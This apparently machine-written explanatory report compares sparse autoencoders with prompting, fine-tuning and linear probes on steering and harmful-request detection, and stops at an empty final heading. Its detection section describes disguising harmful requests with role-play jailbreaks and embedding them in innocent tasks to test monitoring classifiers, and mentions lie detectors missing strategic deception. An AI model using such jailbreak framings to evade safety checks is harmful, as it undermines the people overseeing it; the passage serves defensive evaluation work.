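# When simple baselines beat interpretability methods on practical tasks, and what follows for AI research agents

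## The methods being compared and why practical tasks became the test

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Training a language model on text sets the billions of numerical weights that determine its behavior. Engineers don't choose these weights by hand, and no one can tell how the model works just by reading them. Researchers look for structure in the weights, and in the numbers the model computes while it runs, hoping to describe how it works in terms a person can follow.

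Since 2023, much interpretability research has focused on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features. By 2025, research teams were comparing SAEs with much simpler methods on practical tasks, such as steering what a model writes or flagging harmful requests, and SAEs performed worse in several of those comparisons.

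### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes vectors of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer reads and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model that SAE researchers often use, the residual stream is 2,304 numbers long and passes through 26 layers.

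The simplest way to get information out of an activation is a linear probe. A researcher collects labeled examples, say harmful and harmless prompts, and records the activation h for each. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that the score

ŷ = w·h + b

comes out high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a given activation points that way. A probe is "dense" when it uses the whole activation vector.

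Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability uses a probe to predict negative sentiment in the sentence "This movie was terrible" from the 768 numbers at layer eight. It warns that a successful probe proves the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds that a probe can score well merely because the input text reveals the answer, so the raw score can't be interpreted without knowing what simple features of the input already predict. These warnings matter a great deal to a researcher making claims about how the model works, but not much to an engineer who only wants to catch harmful prompts.

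### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can only look for a concept that somebody has already thought of. SAEs were an attempt to do without labels. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) writes an activation x as the sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where the f's are concept directions and nearly all of the a's are zero. An SAE estimates the a's and f's.

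It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero:

z = ReLU(Ex + a)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, a is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from a learned dictionary D, which holds one direction for each entry of z:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each entry is called a latent. ("Feature" is best kept for the concept that the model supposedly uses, which the latent may or may not match.) Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

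loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the latents, so it penalizes codes that use many of them. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

For example, suppose the activation is x = (3, 4, 2.5) and the dictionary has five directions, with the decoder's offset b at zero. Latent 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the encoder computes its value as 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Latent 5 has the direction (0, 0, 1) and an offset of −0.5, so its value is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Suppose the other three values are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The code is then (0, 5, 0, 0, 2), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The squared error is 0.25. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7, and the loss is 0.95. If a researcher had looked at the texts that activate each latent and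 found French for latent 2 and legal language for latent 5, they could now describe the three opaque numbers as "strongly French, somewhat legal."

Real dictionaries are far larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, or 32 per dimension of the residual stream. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. Their SAE drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, a design called TopK.

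Researchers can also fit a classifier on SAE latents instead of raw activations. A sparse SAE probe is a linear classifier limited to k latents, where k is often very small. Researchers hoped that a classifier built from a few real concepts would pick up fewer accidental patterns in its training data than a dense probe.

### Steering and scoring

Steering means shifting a model's output toward a chosen concept by prompting, further training, or editing activations while the model runs. The usual edit adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv. The direction may come from an SAE's dictionary, a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts.

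*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains that replacing an activation with an SAE's edited reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The measured effect then combines the effect of the edit with the effect of that loss. Adding only the decoded change to the original activation avoids this problem.

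The common score for classifiers is AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Many of the comparisons measure AUROC out of distribution (OOD), on test data that differ in kind from the training data.

### Why researchers turned to practical tasks

Training an SAE rewards close reconstruction and sparse codes, but researchers wanted the directions in its dictionary to match concepts the model itself uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check against. In a research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) doubted whether such "true concepts" exist.

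In the toy case, an SAE that only copies its input can reach the same loss as before. If the dictionary's directions are just the three coordinate axes, the latents are the input's own coordinates, 3, 4 and 2.5. The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 9.5 = 0.95. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives such copying as a reason why reconstruction error alone cannot evaluate an SAE. Changing λ would make the two losses differ, but the researcher chooses λ, and its value carries no information about the model.

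Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower error at a given level of sparsity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team's members wrote that they could not say what the improvement meant. Zero error would have been ideal but was never realistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for a given purpose.

Later experiments confirmed this worry. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. When some directions were common and most were rare, as seems to happen in real models, the reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK, the best of them, recovered 43%. The reconstruction score therefore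 did not reveal how many directions the SAEs had missed. The failure was not universal, since TopK found nearly all the directions in an easier version where every direction was equally common, although the other three designs found almost none.

The same group trained SAEs on real activations, where the true features are unknown, with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of whether verbal descriptions of the latents predict when they activate, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. Normal SAEs may still learn something, but a good score on this test is weak evidence that they have learned the right features.

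Other proxy measures also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the metrics in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite. At some settings, scores on two of them fell as training went on, which, taken literally, would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, had argued for a different kind of evidence in an August 2024 talk, which he later wrote up as *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*. He worried that an interpretability finding might be an illusion, or might be true but unimportant. His example of an illusion is the saliency map, a picture that is supposed to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. These maps looked convincing, but researchers later got equally convincing ones when they applied the technique to a network with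 random weights. Marks proposed showing that a finding lets someone do a job better than they could without it, since an illusory finding shouldn't help in practice.

Such a job is a downstream task, one that a person can state and score without mentioning interpretability. Making a model more honest qualifies, but finding the circuit behind a behavior does not, because only an interpretability method could attempt it. Marks also asks that the method win "in a fair fight" against baselines, the simpler methods it must beat to show that it adds anything. Someone who proposes to use data about honesty to make a model more honest by editing its activations should also try telling the model to be honest, putting the same data in the prompt, and fine-tuning on it. In a fair fight, the baselines must keep to the stated conditions. Marks does not think interpretability has to win "no holds barred"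 contests yet, where someone using a baseline could collect better data.

Smith and colleagues similarly reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should make something new possible now. They would have been encouraged even if an SAE had fallen just short of the baseline, as long as it was doing something different. In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue more generally that the field should judge its work by whether it supports concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

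Downstream tasks can also automatically provide an outcome reward for research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and revise experiments by themselves. An outcome reward is a training or selection signal that depends only on how well the result scores on a task, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation is correct.

A task score is still a proxy. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish usefulness from three other questions: whether an SAE recovers the intended structure, whether the descriptions of its latents are accurate, and whether an explanation matches the computation the model performs. An SAE could do well on any one of these four and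 badly on the rest, so losing to a baseline on a practical task is mainly evidence about usefulness and only indirect evidence about the other three.

### Whether a linear probe counts as interpretability

In several of the comparisons, a linear probe beats the SAE, but researchers disagree about whether a linear probe is a simple baseline or an interpretability method.

In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks defines interpretability as "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation." A probe used only as a classifier doesn't meet this definition, because nobody learns anything from the direction it found. In an exchange about the DeepMind results, Marks said that such a probe should count as a non-interpretability baseline. But he said probes were arguably an interpretability technique when researchers used them to discover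 accidental patterns in a dataset.

Many people use the word more loosely. Garg calls probes "the workhorse of interpretability." In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability," from a strict one that requires a causal claim to a broad one that covers any exploration of a model's internals. A forum post, *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, describes how the term's meaning drifted from reverse-engineering a network's mechanisms toward the broad sense, and one commenter objects to applying the term to linear probes.

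The DeepMind team's scheme separates two questions that people in this debate tend to conflate. One is whether a method uses the model's internals (a white-box method) or only its inputs and outputs (a black-box method). The other is whether the method's purpose is understanding.

| | Aims at understanding | Aims only at a result |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Reading SAE latents to explain a behavior | A probe as a monitor; steering by editing activations |
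| Black-box | Reading a model's written reasoning | Prompting; ordinary fine-tuning |

Under this scheme, a probe used as a monitor is not interpretability in the narrow sense either. The team still counts it as part of its work, which now covers anything that uses a model's internals or aims to understand models. So the two camps largely agree about what such a probe does, but not about whether the field should get credit when it works.

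Marks holds SAEs to the same standard. He does not regard it as a fair test of interpretability when an algorithm picks a few latents for a classifier and nobody reads them, because this makes no use of human understanding. He would accept a version in which a person decides which latents the classifier may use.

The choice of definition affects only some verdicts. Everyone would count prompting, fine-tuning and deleting words from the training data as baselines. But when a probe beats an SAE, the result is a loss for interpretability under Marks's definition and a win for one interpretability method over another under the broad one. The rest of this report follows Marks in counting a probe used only as a classifier as a baseline, and notes where the broad definition would change the verdict.

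## Benchmark experiments on steering a model's output

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first common benchmark for comparing ways to steer a model. Its main result is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

AxBench covers the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). Each layer has its own list of 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees." The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs SAE latents with short descriptions written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini wrote 144 training examples for each concept. Half are responses that include the concept, and half are ordinary responses.

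The steered model then has to respond to an everyday instruction while including the concept, which is usually unrelated to the instruction. Every concept began as the description of a latent in the SAE under test, so one might expect the SAE to have an advantage.

### How the benchmark scores a response

A language model judges each response on three scales from 0 to 2: whether the concept appears (c), whether the response addresses the instruction (i), and whether the text is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

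score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero.

Two outputs from a later experiment by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show the effect of scoring with a harmonic mean. They boosted an "alcohol" latent and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The judge gave the response 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they boosted a "China" latent and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave that response 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency, which has a harmonic mean of 0 and an ordinary average of 1.0.

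Activation steering typically fails by leaving the concept out when it is too weak or ruining the answer when it is too strong. AxBench's scoring formula penalizes both failures, so a method scores well only if some intermediate strength avoids them. AxBench uses ten instructions per concept, five to choose the strength and five to test the method.

The scores are averages and may not reflect a typical response. An average of 0.165 could mean that about one response in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero.

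### How each method steers

In the prompting method, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model being steered to include a given concept, and this instruction goes before the user's request. The instructions average 93 tokens, and the method needs no training examples.

**LoRA** is a form of fine-tuning that trains few weights. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a correction AB, where A is tall and narrow and B is short and wide, so the layer computes x(W + AB) instead of xW. A full matrix of 2,304 by 2,304 has about 5.3 million weights, while a correction of rank 4 has 18,432. Training makes the model more likely to produce the 72 example responses that contain the concept.

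**LoReFT.** This method leaves the weights alone and trains an edit to the activations:

h → h + (hW₁ + b − hW₂)W₂ᵀ

Here hW₂ is the activation's current position along a few learned directions, and hW₁ + b is its target position. The edit moves the activation from the first to the second and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It applies only to prompt tokens.

**Difference-in-means** requires no training. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations.

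**ReFT-r1**, introduced in AxBench, also adds a single direction, but learns it by training. The direction w is trained both to detect the concept, through the score ReLU(h·w), and to make responses containing the concept more likely when w is added to the activations.

**SAE.** The researcher takes the latent whose description supplied the concept and adds a multiple of its dictionary direction to the model's activations. Like prompting, this method starts from only a description, while the four methods listed between the two learn from labeled examples.

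### What AxBench found

The table gives steering scores for both layers of the larger model, and the average over all four layers in the benchmark.

| Method | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average, all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
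| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE, a gap that would matter to a research agent rewarded by this score. Prompting's lead over fine-tuning depends heavily on model size. At layer 20 of the 2B model, prompting scored 0.731 and fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.714. On the 9B model, prompting scored far higher than every other method, probably because larger models follow instructions better, which improves prompting without extra work for the user.

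*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) replicated the prompting result on Gemma-2-9B with newly written prompts, getting 1.079, almost exactly the original figure.

Under Marks's definition, only the SAE result tests an interpretability method, because only that result relies on a description of a latent. Under the broad definition, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 are also interpretability methods, so AxBench shows that labeled data helps interpretability methods but that prompting still beats them.

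### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

AxBench also measured detection, meaning how well each method separates texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The ranking was quite different from the one for steering. Difference-in-means had an average AUROC of 0.942, a linear probe 0.940, prompting 0.929 and the SAE 0.695.

The SAE did much better when the researchers ignored the descriptions and chose the latent that best separated the labeled training examples. Its AUROC was then 0.917. So for most concepts the dictionary contained a latent that tracked the concept fairly well, but it often wasn't the one whose description matched. The automatic descriptions therefore account for much of the SAE's poor detection.

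Choosing latents by their descriptions doesn't account for the poor steering. On the 9B model, latents chosen with labels scored 0.186 and 0.143 on steering, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for latents chosen by description. A latent that responds reliably to a concept may have little effect on whether the model produces that concept.

The linear probe is a more extreme case, since it detected concepts almost perfectly but scored 0.098 on steering, below even the SAE. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers, both containing a background quantity n that varies from text to text, and the concept adds 1 to the first number. Texts without the concept look like (n, n), and texts with it look like (n + 1, n). The best probe is w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the background and leaves 0 or 1. But steering (n, n) along (1, −1) also lowers the second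 number, giving (n + 1, n − 1), which no natural text produces. Difference-in-means gives (1, 0), which is a worse detector when n varies a lot but steers correctly because it changes only the first number.

Jørgensen and Hansen borrow a related argument from brain imaging for steering with an SAE's decoder rather than its encoder. The decoder has to reproduce what a concept adds to the activation, while the encoder only has to recognize the concept. AxBench did not establish that this is why probes steer badly, but the example shows that the two results are compatible.

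### Objections to the benchmark

The most serious objection is to the concepts, which are automatic descriptions of SAE latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions lean toward single tokens. If a description is wrong, the SAE gets a zero for steering toward what the latent really represents. The other methods avoid this problem because they learn or receive the concept as described. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that concepts taken from SAE latents are often very fine-grained and follow no scheme of topics or levels, and that the instructions are sampled at random rather than chosen to suit the concept.

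This is a good reason not to treat 0.165 as a limit on what SAE directions can do. It is a weaker defense of SAEs as a tool, because anyone using one in early 2025 would have had to rely on much the same descriptions.

Another concern is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the training responses and the steering prompts and also judged the results, so it could favor text that reflects its own idea of what a concept involves. Jørgensen and Hansen found clear mistakes in its ratings. For example, with a "Spain" latent boosted, the steered model wrote code that printed "Hola mundo" and included a Spanish comment, and the judge gave it 0 for concept. They also asked a small group of Danish undergraduates to rate steered texts. The students were somewhat more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some scales, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored one steering method over another. The trial was too small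 to rule out such a bias, though it would have to be very large to explain a fivefold difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow prompts. The objection matters if the question is how well researchers understand activations, but for a practical task this training is an advantage of prompting that every user of the model already has.

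### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Researchers normally describe a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, which shows what it responds to but not how it affects the model's output. Arad and colleagues measured that effect by giving each latent an "output score".

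They first multiply the latent's dictionary direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token predictions. This gives the 20 tokens that the latent should promote most. Then they boost the latent strongly while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and check whether any of those tokens becomes a likely next word. For the highest-ranked of the 20, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, they compute

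(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value without the boost. For a token near the top of the ranking, this is close to its probability.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an output score near zero. Boosting it moderately has no useful effect, and boosting it strongly makes the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Boosting it at the right strength makes the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. Across the model, latents in early layers mostly responded to input, those in late layers mostly affected output, and few did both.

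On AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 achieved steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as nearly a threefold improvement on AxBench. At layer 31, the SAE scored higher than ReFT-r1 (0.401) but lower than LoRA (0.580). At layer 20, it scored lower than both.

The size of the gain is doubtful for three reasons.

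- Their own run without any filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, already well above AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with that run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31.
- They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five responses and then take the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower result. Suppose one response gets 2, 0 and 2 and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives 0, and theirs gives 1.2.
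- They average only over the latents that pass the filter. The published scores for LoRA and prompting cover every concept, including the ones that the filter removed.

The third point matters most in practice because the filter can't help someone who wants to steer with a particular concept if that concept's latent fails the test. The filter is still a good way to find latents that can steer, and it needs no labeled data.

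Other researchers have since looked for better ways to choose which latents to steer with. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents by how much boosting them changes the model's next-token predictions. This raised the AxBench judge's scores on all three models tested, with the largest relative gain on Gemma-2-2B and the smallest on Gemma-2-9B. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) proposes steering with neighboring latents as well as the top-ranked ones.

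In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how hard a latent is to steer from the dictionary alone, without running the model. They measured how crowded each direction's neighborhood is and how close its nearest neighbors are. These measures separated latents that are easy to steer from those that are hard to steer with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.82, depending on the conditions, and worked less well in deep layers. They could save some tuning but are too weak to replace trying the latent out.

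### Choosing and labeling latents with supervision

Jørgensen and Hansen's May 2026 paper is the most direct rebuttal. They kept the SAEs but replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from human-tagged data.

The data were posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball." For every latent and every tag, the researchers treated the latent as a simple classifier that predicts the tag when the latent is active on more than some fraction τ of the post's tokens. They scored each pair with a modified F1 score:

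F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP counts the tagged posts that the latent flags, FP the untagged posts it flags, and FN the tagged posts it misses. The weight w corrects for how common the tag is. With the chosen settings, a tag found on 1% of posts has a w of about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This makes sense for user-chosen tags, because people often mention a topic without tagging it but seldom tag a topic they never mention.

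They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low output score (Arad and colleagues' measure), and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. To steer, they set the latent to a fixed value and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. They tried 20 strengths for each latent on 20 instructions, with cross-validation so that no response was used to choose the strength at which it was scored.

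On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA. The researchers tuned their procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and it also worked at layer 17, which they had not used for tuning. A control run with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions gave scores much like AxBench's, so more careful tuning of the steering strength is unlikely to explain the improvement.

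Part of the improvement came from the choice of latents and not just from better labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected latents their old Neuronpedia descriptions, the latents still steered better than random ones. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This is somewhat surprising, because nothing else in the procedure checks whether a latent affects the output. It also fits poorly with AxBench's finding that using labels to choose latents did not improve steering. One difference is that AxBench needed a latent for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches.

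According to their title, SAEs "can outperform simple baselines," but this depends on the baseline. On the new concepts, they ran only one baseline, prompting, and it beat the SAE. Their comparison with LoRA uses AxBench's published score, which is for different concepts and layers. Compared the same way, a score at LoRA's level is well above difference-in-means, close to ReFT-r1 at layer 20, and below LoReFT.

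Stack Exchange tags are probably also easier targets than Neuronpedia's descriptions. Prompting scored higher on the tags too, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the simpler labels. LoRA might also have improved if they had trained it on the tags. They give a good reason to doubt that easier labels explain everything: on the concept rating alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed for the tags but stayed wide for Neuronpedia's descriptions. However, the same procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, so the result has not carried over to a second model family.

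The SAE's dictionary is still unsupervised in this setup, but the steering method as a whole is not. Human tags determine which latent to use and what to call it, and the judge's ratings determine how strongly to steer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. In these terms, their procedure searches the many directions the SAE has already learned for ones that fit the labels, whereas difference-in-means computes a direction from the labels. The experiment doesn't test whether an SAE can reveal concepts nobody had thought to label.

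The researchers call steering with latents "controlled damage" that makes the model less useful in a product, and they think its main value is in research. For example, if boosting a latent makes the model talk about baseball, that is causal evidence that "baseball" is the right label for the latent.

### Later results on the same benchmark

The baselines have since improved. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a rank-8 LoRA on AxBench's 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B, chose the learning rate by steering score, and reached 0.914. At layer 20 of the same model, AxBench had reported 0.641 for LoRA and 0.731 for prompting. Much of LoRA's original shortfall may therefore have come from poor tuning, and "LoRA-level" steering is a weaker result than it appeared in 2025.

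Methods that edit activations have improved too. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by some of the AxBench researchers, introduces a method called RePS. It trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. The model learns to prefer the response with the concept when the steering direction is added, and the one without it when the direction is removed. The researchers also tested whether RePS could keep a concept out of the model's answers. It withstood adversarial prompts that defeated a written instruction to avoid the concept. The main AxBench score doesn't measure this practical advantage over prompting.

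Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went on to beat prompting at AxBench's main task. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changes them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Most steering methods push equally hard everywhere. Theirs lets the activation decide:

h → h + α · ReLU(h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and the ReLU term sets how strongly to apply it at each token. The method applies this edit at every layer and trains it to reproduce the activations that a successful steering prompt would cause.

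| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE (AxBench) | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single direction | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting (AxBench) | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The method's gain over prompting came from answers that included the concept more fully, but on the 2B model those answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. The method also did worse on IFEval, a test of formatting instructions that a script can check without a language model as judge. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with prompting alone and 71.9% with the best activation method alone. Combining a prompt with a single-layer version of the edit raised this to 93.1%.

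The new methods learn their directions from examples and use no dictionary, so their results don't strengthen the case for SAEs. Heyman and Vandeputte's finished method isn't interpretability by Marks's definition either. But they arrived at its design by studying what prompts do to activations, so understanding the model helped them invent a method that scored better.

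## A controlled test of detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In AxBench's detection test, a linear probe beat single SAE latents even when the researchers used labels to choose the latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a detection task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They trained classifiers to recognize when a user is asking a chat model for something harmful, then tested them on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. A dense linear probe made almost no mistakes. Classifiers built from a few SAE latents did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had hoped they would do better than the probe.

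### Why a few latents might generalize better

A classifier can learn patterns that won't help it later. Some are noise, which holds only in the training examples. Others are spurious correlations, which hold in all data of the same kind as the training data but fail elsewhere. For instance, if all the harmless training prompts and none of the harmful ones were questions, a classifier could score well by looking for question marks, but it would then mistake harmful requests phrased as questions for harmless ones.

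More training data removes noise but not spurious correlations. Performance on out-of-distribution prompts therefore depends on whether a classifier relies on spurious patterns or the true signal. A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B can add up many faint cues because it has 3,584 weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream, while a sparse SAE probe with k = 5 has only five weights.

Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have latents for them. A sparse probe, limited to a few latents, would then use those and leave out the faint cues. They expected the dense probe to do better on familiar data, because it learns its direction from the labels, but thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar data.

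### How the team built the test

The experiment used layer 20 of the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

A list of suspicious words might be enough to catch harmful prompts that state their purpose plainly, so the team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to ignore its safety training. Most of the jailbreaks were role-play framings, and one was a machine-generated string of characters. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful by placing a harmful request inside an innocent task, such as counting the request's words. The test data differed from the training data in all these respects.

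| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench, a public collection | AdvBench, another public collection |
| Harmless prompts | Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions | Prompts that sound toxic but aren't; an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four types | Two other types |
| Innocent tasks applied to harmful text | Counting its words; ignoring it in a list of instructions | Repeating it in capitals; finding synonyms for its key words |
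| Number of examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder.

A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activations, but the classifier has to return one score. The team tried using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and using only the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn. Both methods worked about equally well.

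To build a sparse probe, the researchers ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, and kept the top k. They also tried a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then refitted the classifier on the latents with nonzero weights. The two methods gave similar results.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. They were trained on web text and similar material, so they might have lacked latents for things that matter mainly in conversations. The team therefore fine-tuned them on chat data. It also trained some SAEs from scratch on chat data, which worked about as well as fine-tuning.

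### What the probes achieved

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and just over 0.999 on the OOD data. This means it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one less than once in a thousand pairs of unfamiliar prompts.

Single latents did much worse than the dense probe and could not even fit the training data, although the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some OOD tests. Sparse probes with about 20 latents could fit the training data and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the dense probe on the OOD prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

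The team had predicted the opposite, but the dense probe's score limits what the experiment can show about their hypothesis. Its AUROC was above 0.999, so a sparse probe could at best have tied it. The dense probe evidently hadn't relied on any spurious correlation that the OOD data would expose, which left almost nothing for sparsity to fix. This may be partly because the team had already cleaned such patterns out of the data, with help from SAEs. The experiment does show that restricting a probe to a few latents can hurt its performance, but not whether the restriction would help on a task where a dense probe goes wrong.

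### What the reconstruction test isolates

A sparse SAE probe can use only a few latents, and it has no access to information the SAE failed to encode. Smith and colleagues separated these two limitations by training an ordinary dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x.

The reconstruction is a sum of dictionary directions, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, so the probe's score on it is

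w·x̂ = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·b

plus the probe's own offset. Every active latent can contribute to this score, and the probe has as many weights as one on the original activations. If it still does worse, the likely cause is the missing part, x − x̂.

The toy SAE from the opening section shows how an SAE can lose a concept. Its latent 5 stays at zero unless the third number of the activation is above 0.5. Suppose a concept adds 0.4 to a third number that is otherwise zero. A linear probe on the original activation can detect the concept perfectly. But the third number of the reconstruction is zero whether or not the concept is present, so no probe on the reconstruction can detect it.

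The table shows how much worse the dense probe performed when it used reconstructions. Smith and colleagues don't name the metric here, but it is presumably AUROC.

| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means the probe misranked about 5% of pairs instead of fewer than 0.1%. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of that loss.

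The SAE reconstructions kept nearly everything a probe needed to separate familiar prompts, but lost some of what it needed for unfamiliar ones. A plausible explanation is that the training data offered several cues that worked equally well, and the SAE preserved some but weakened the ones that carry over to new prompts. An SAE developer who tested only on familiar data would have missed the problem.

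### Four possible explanations

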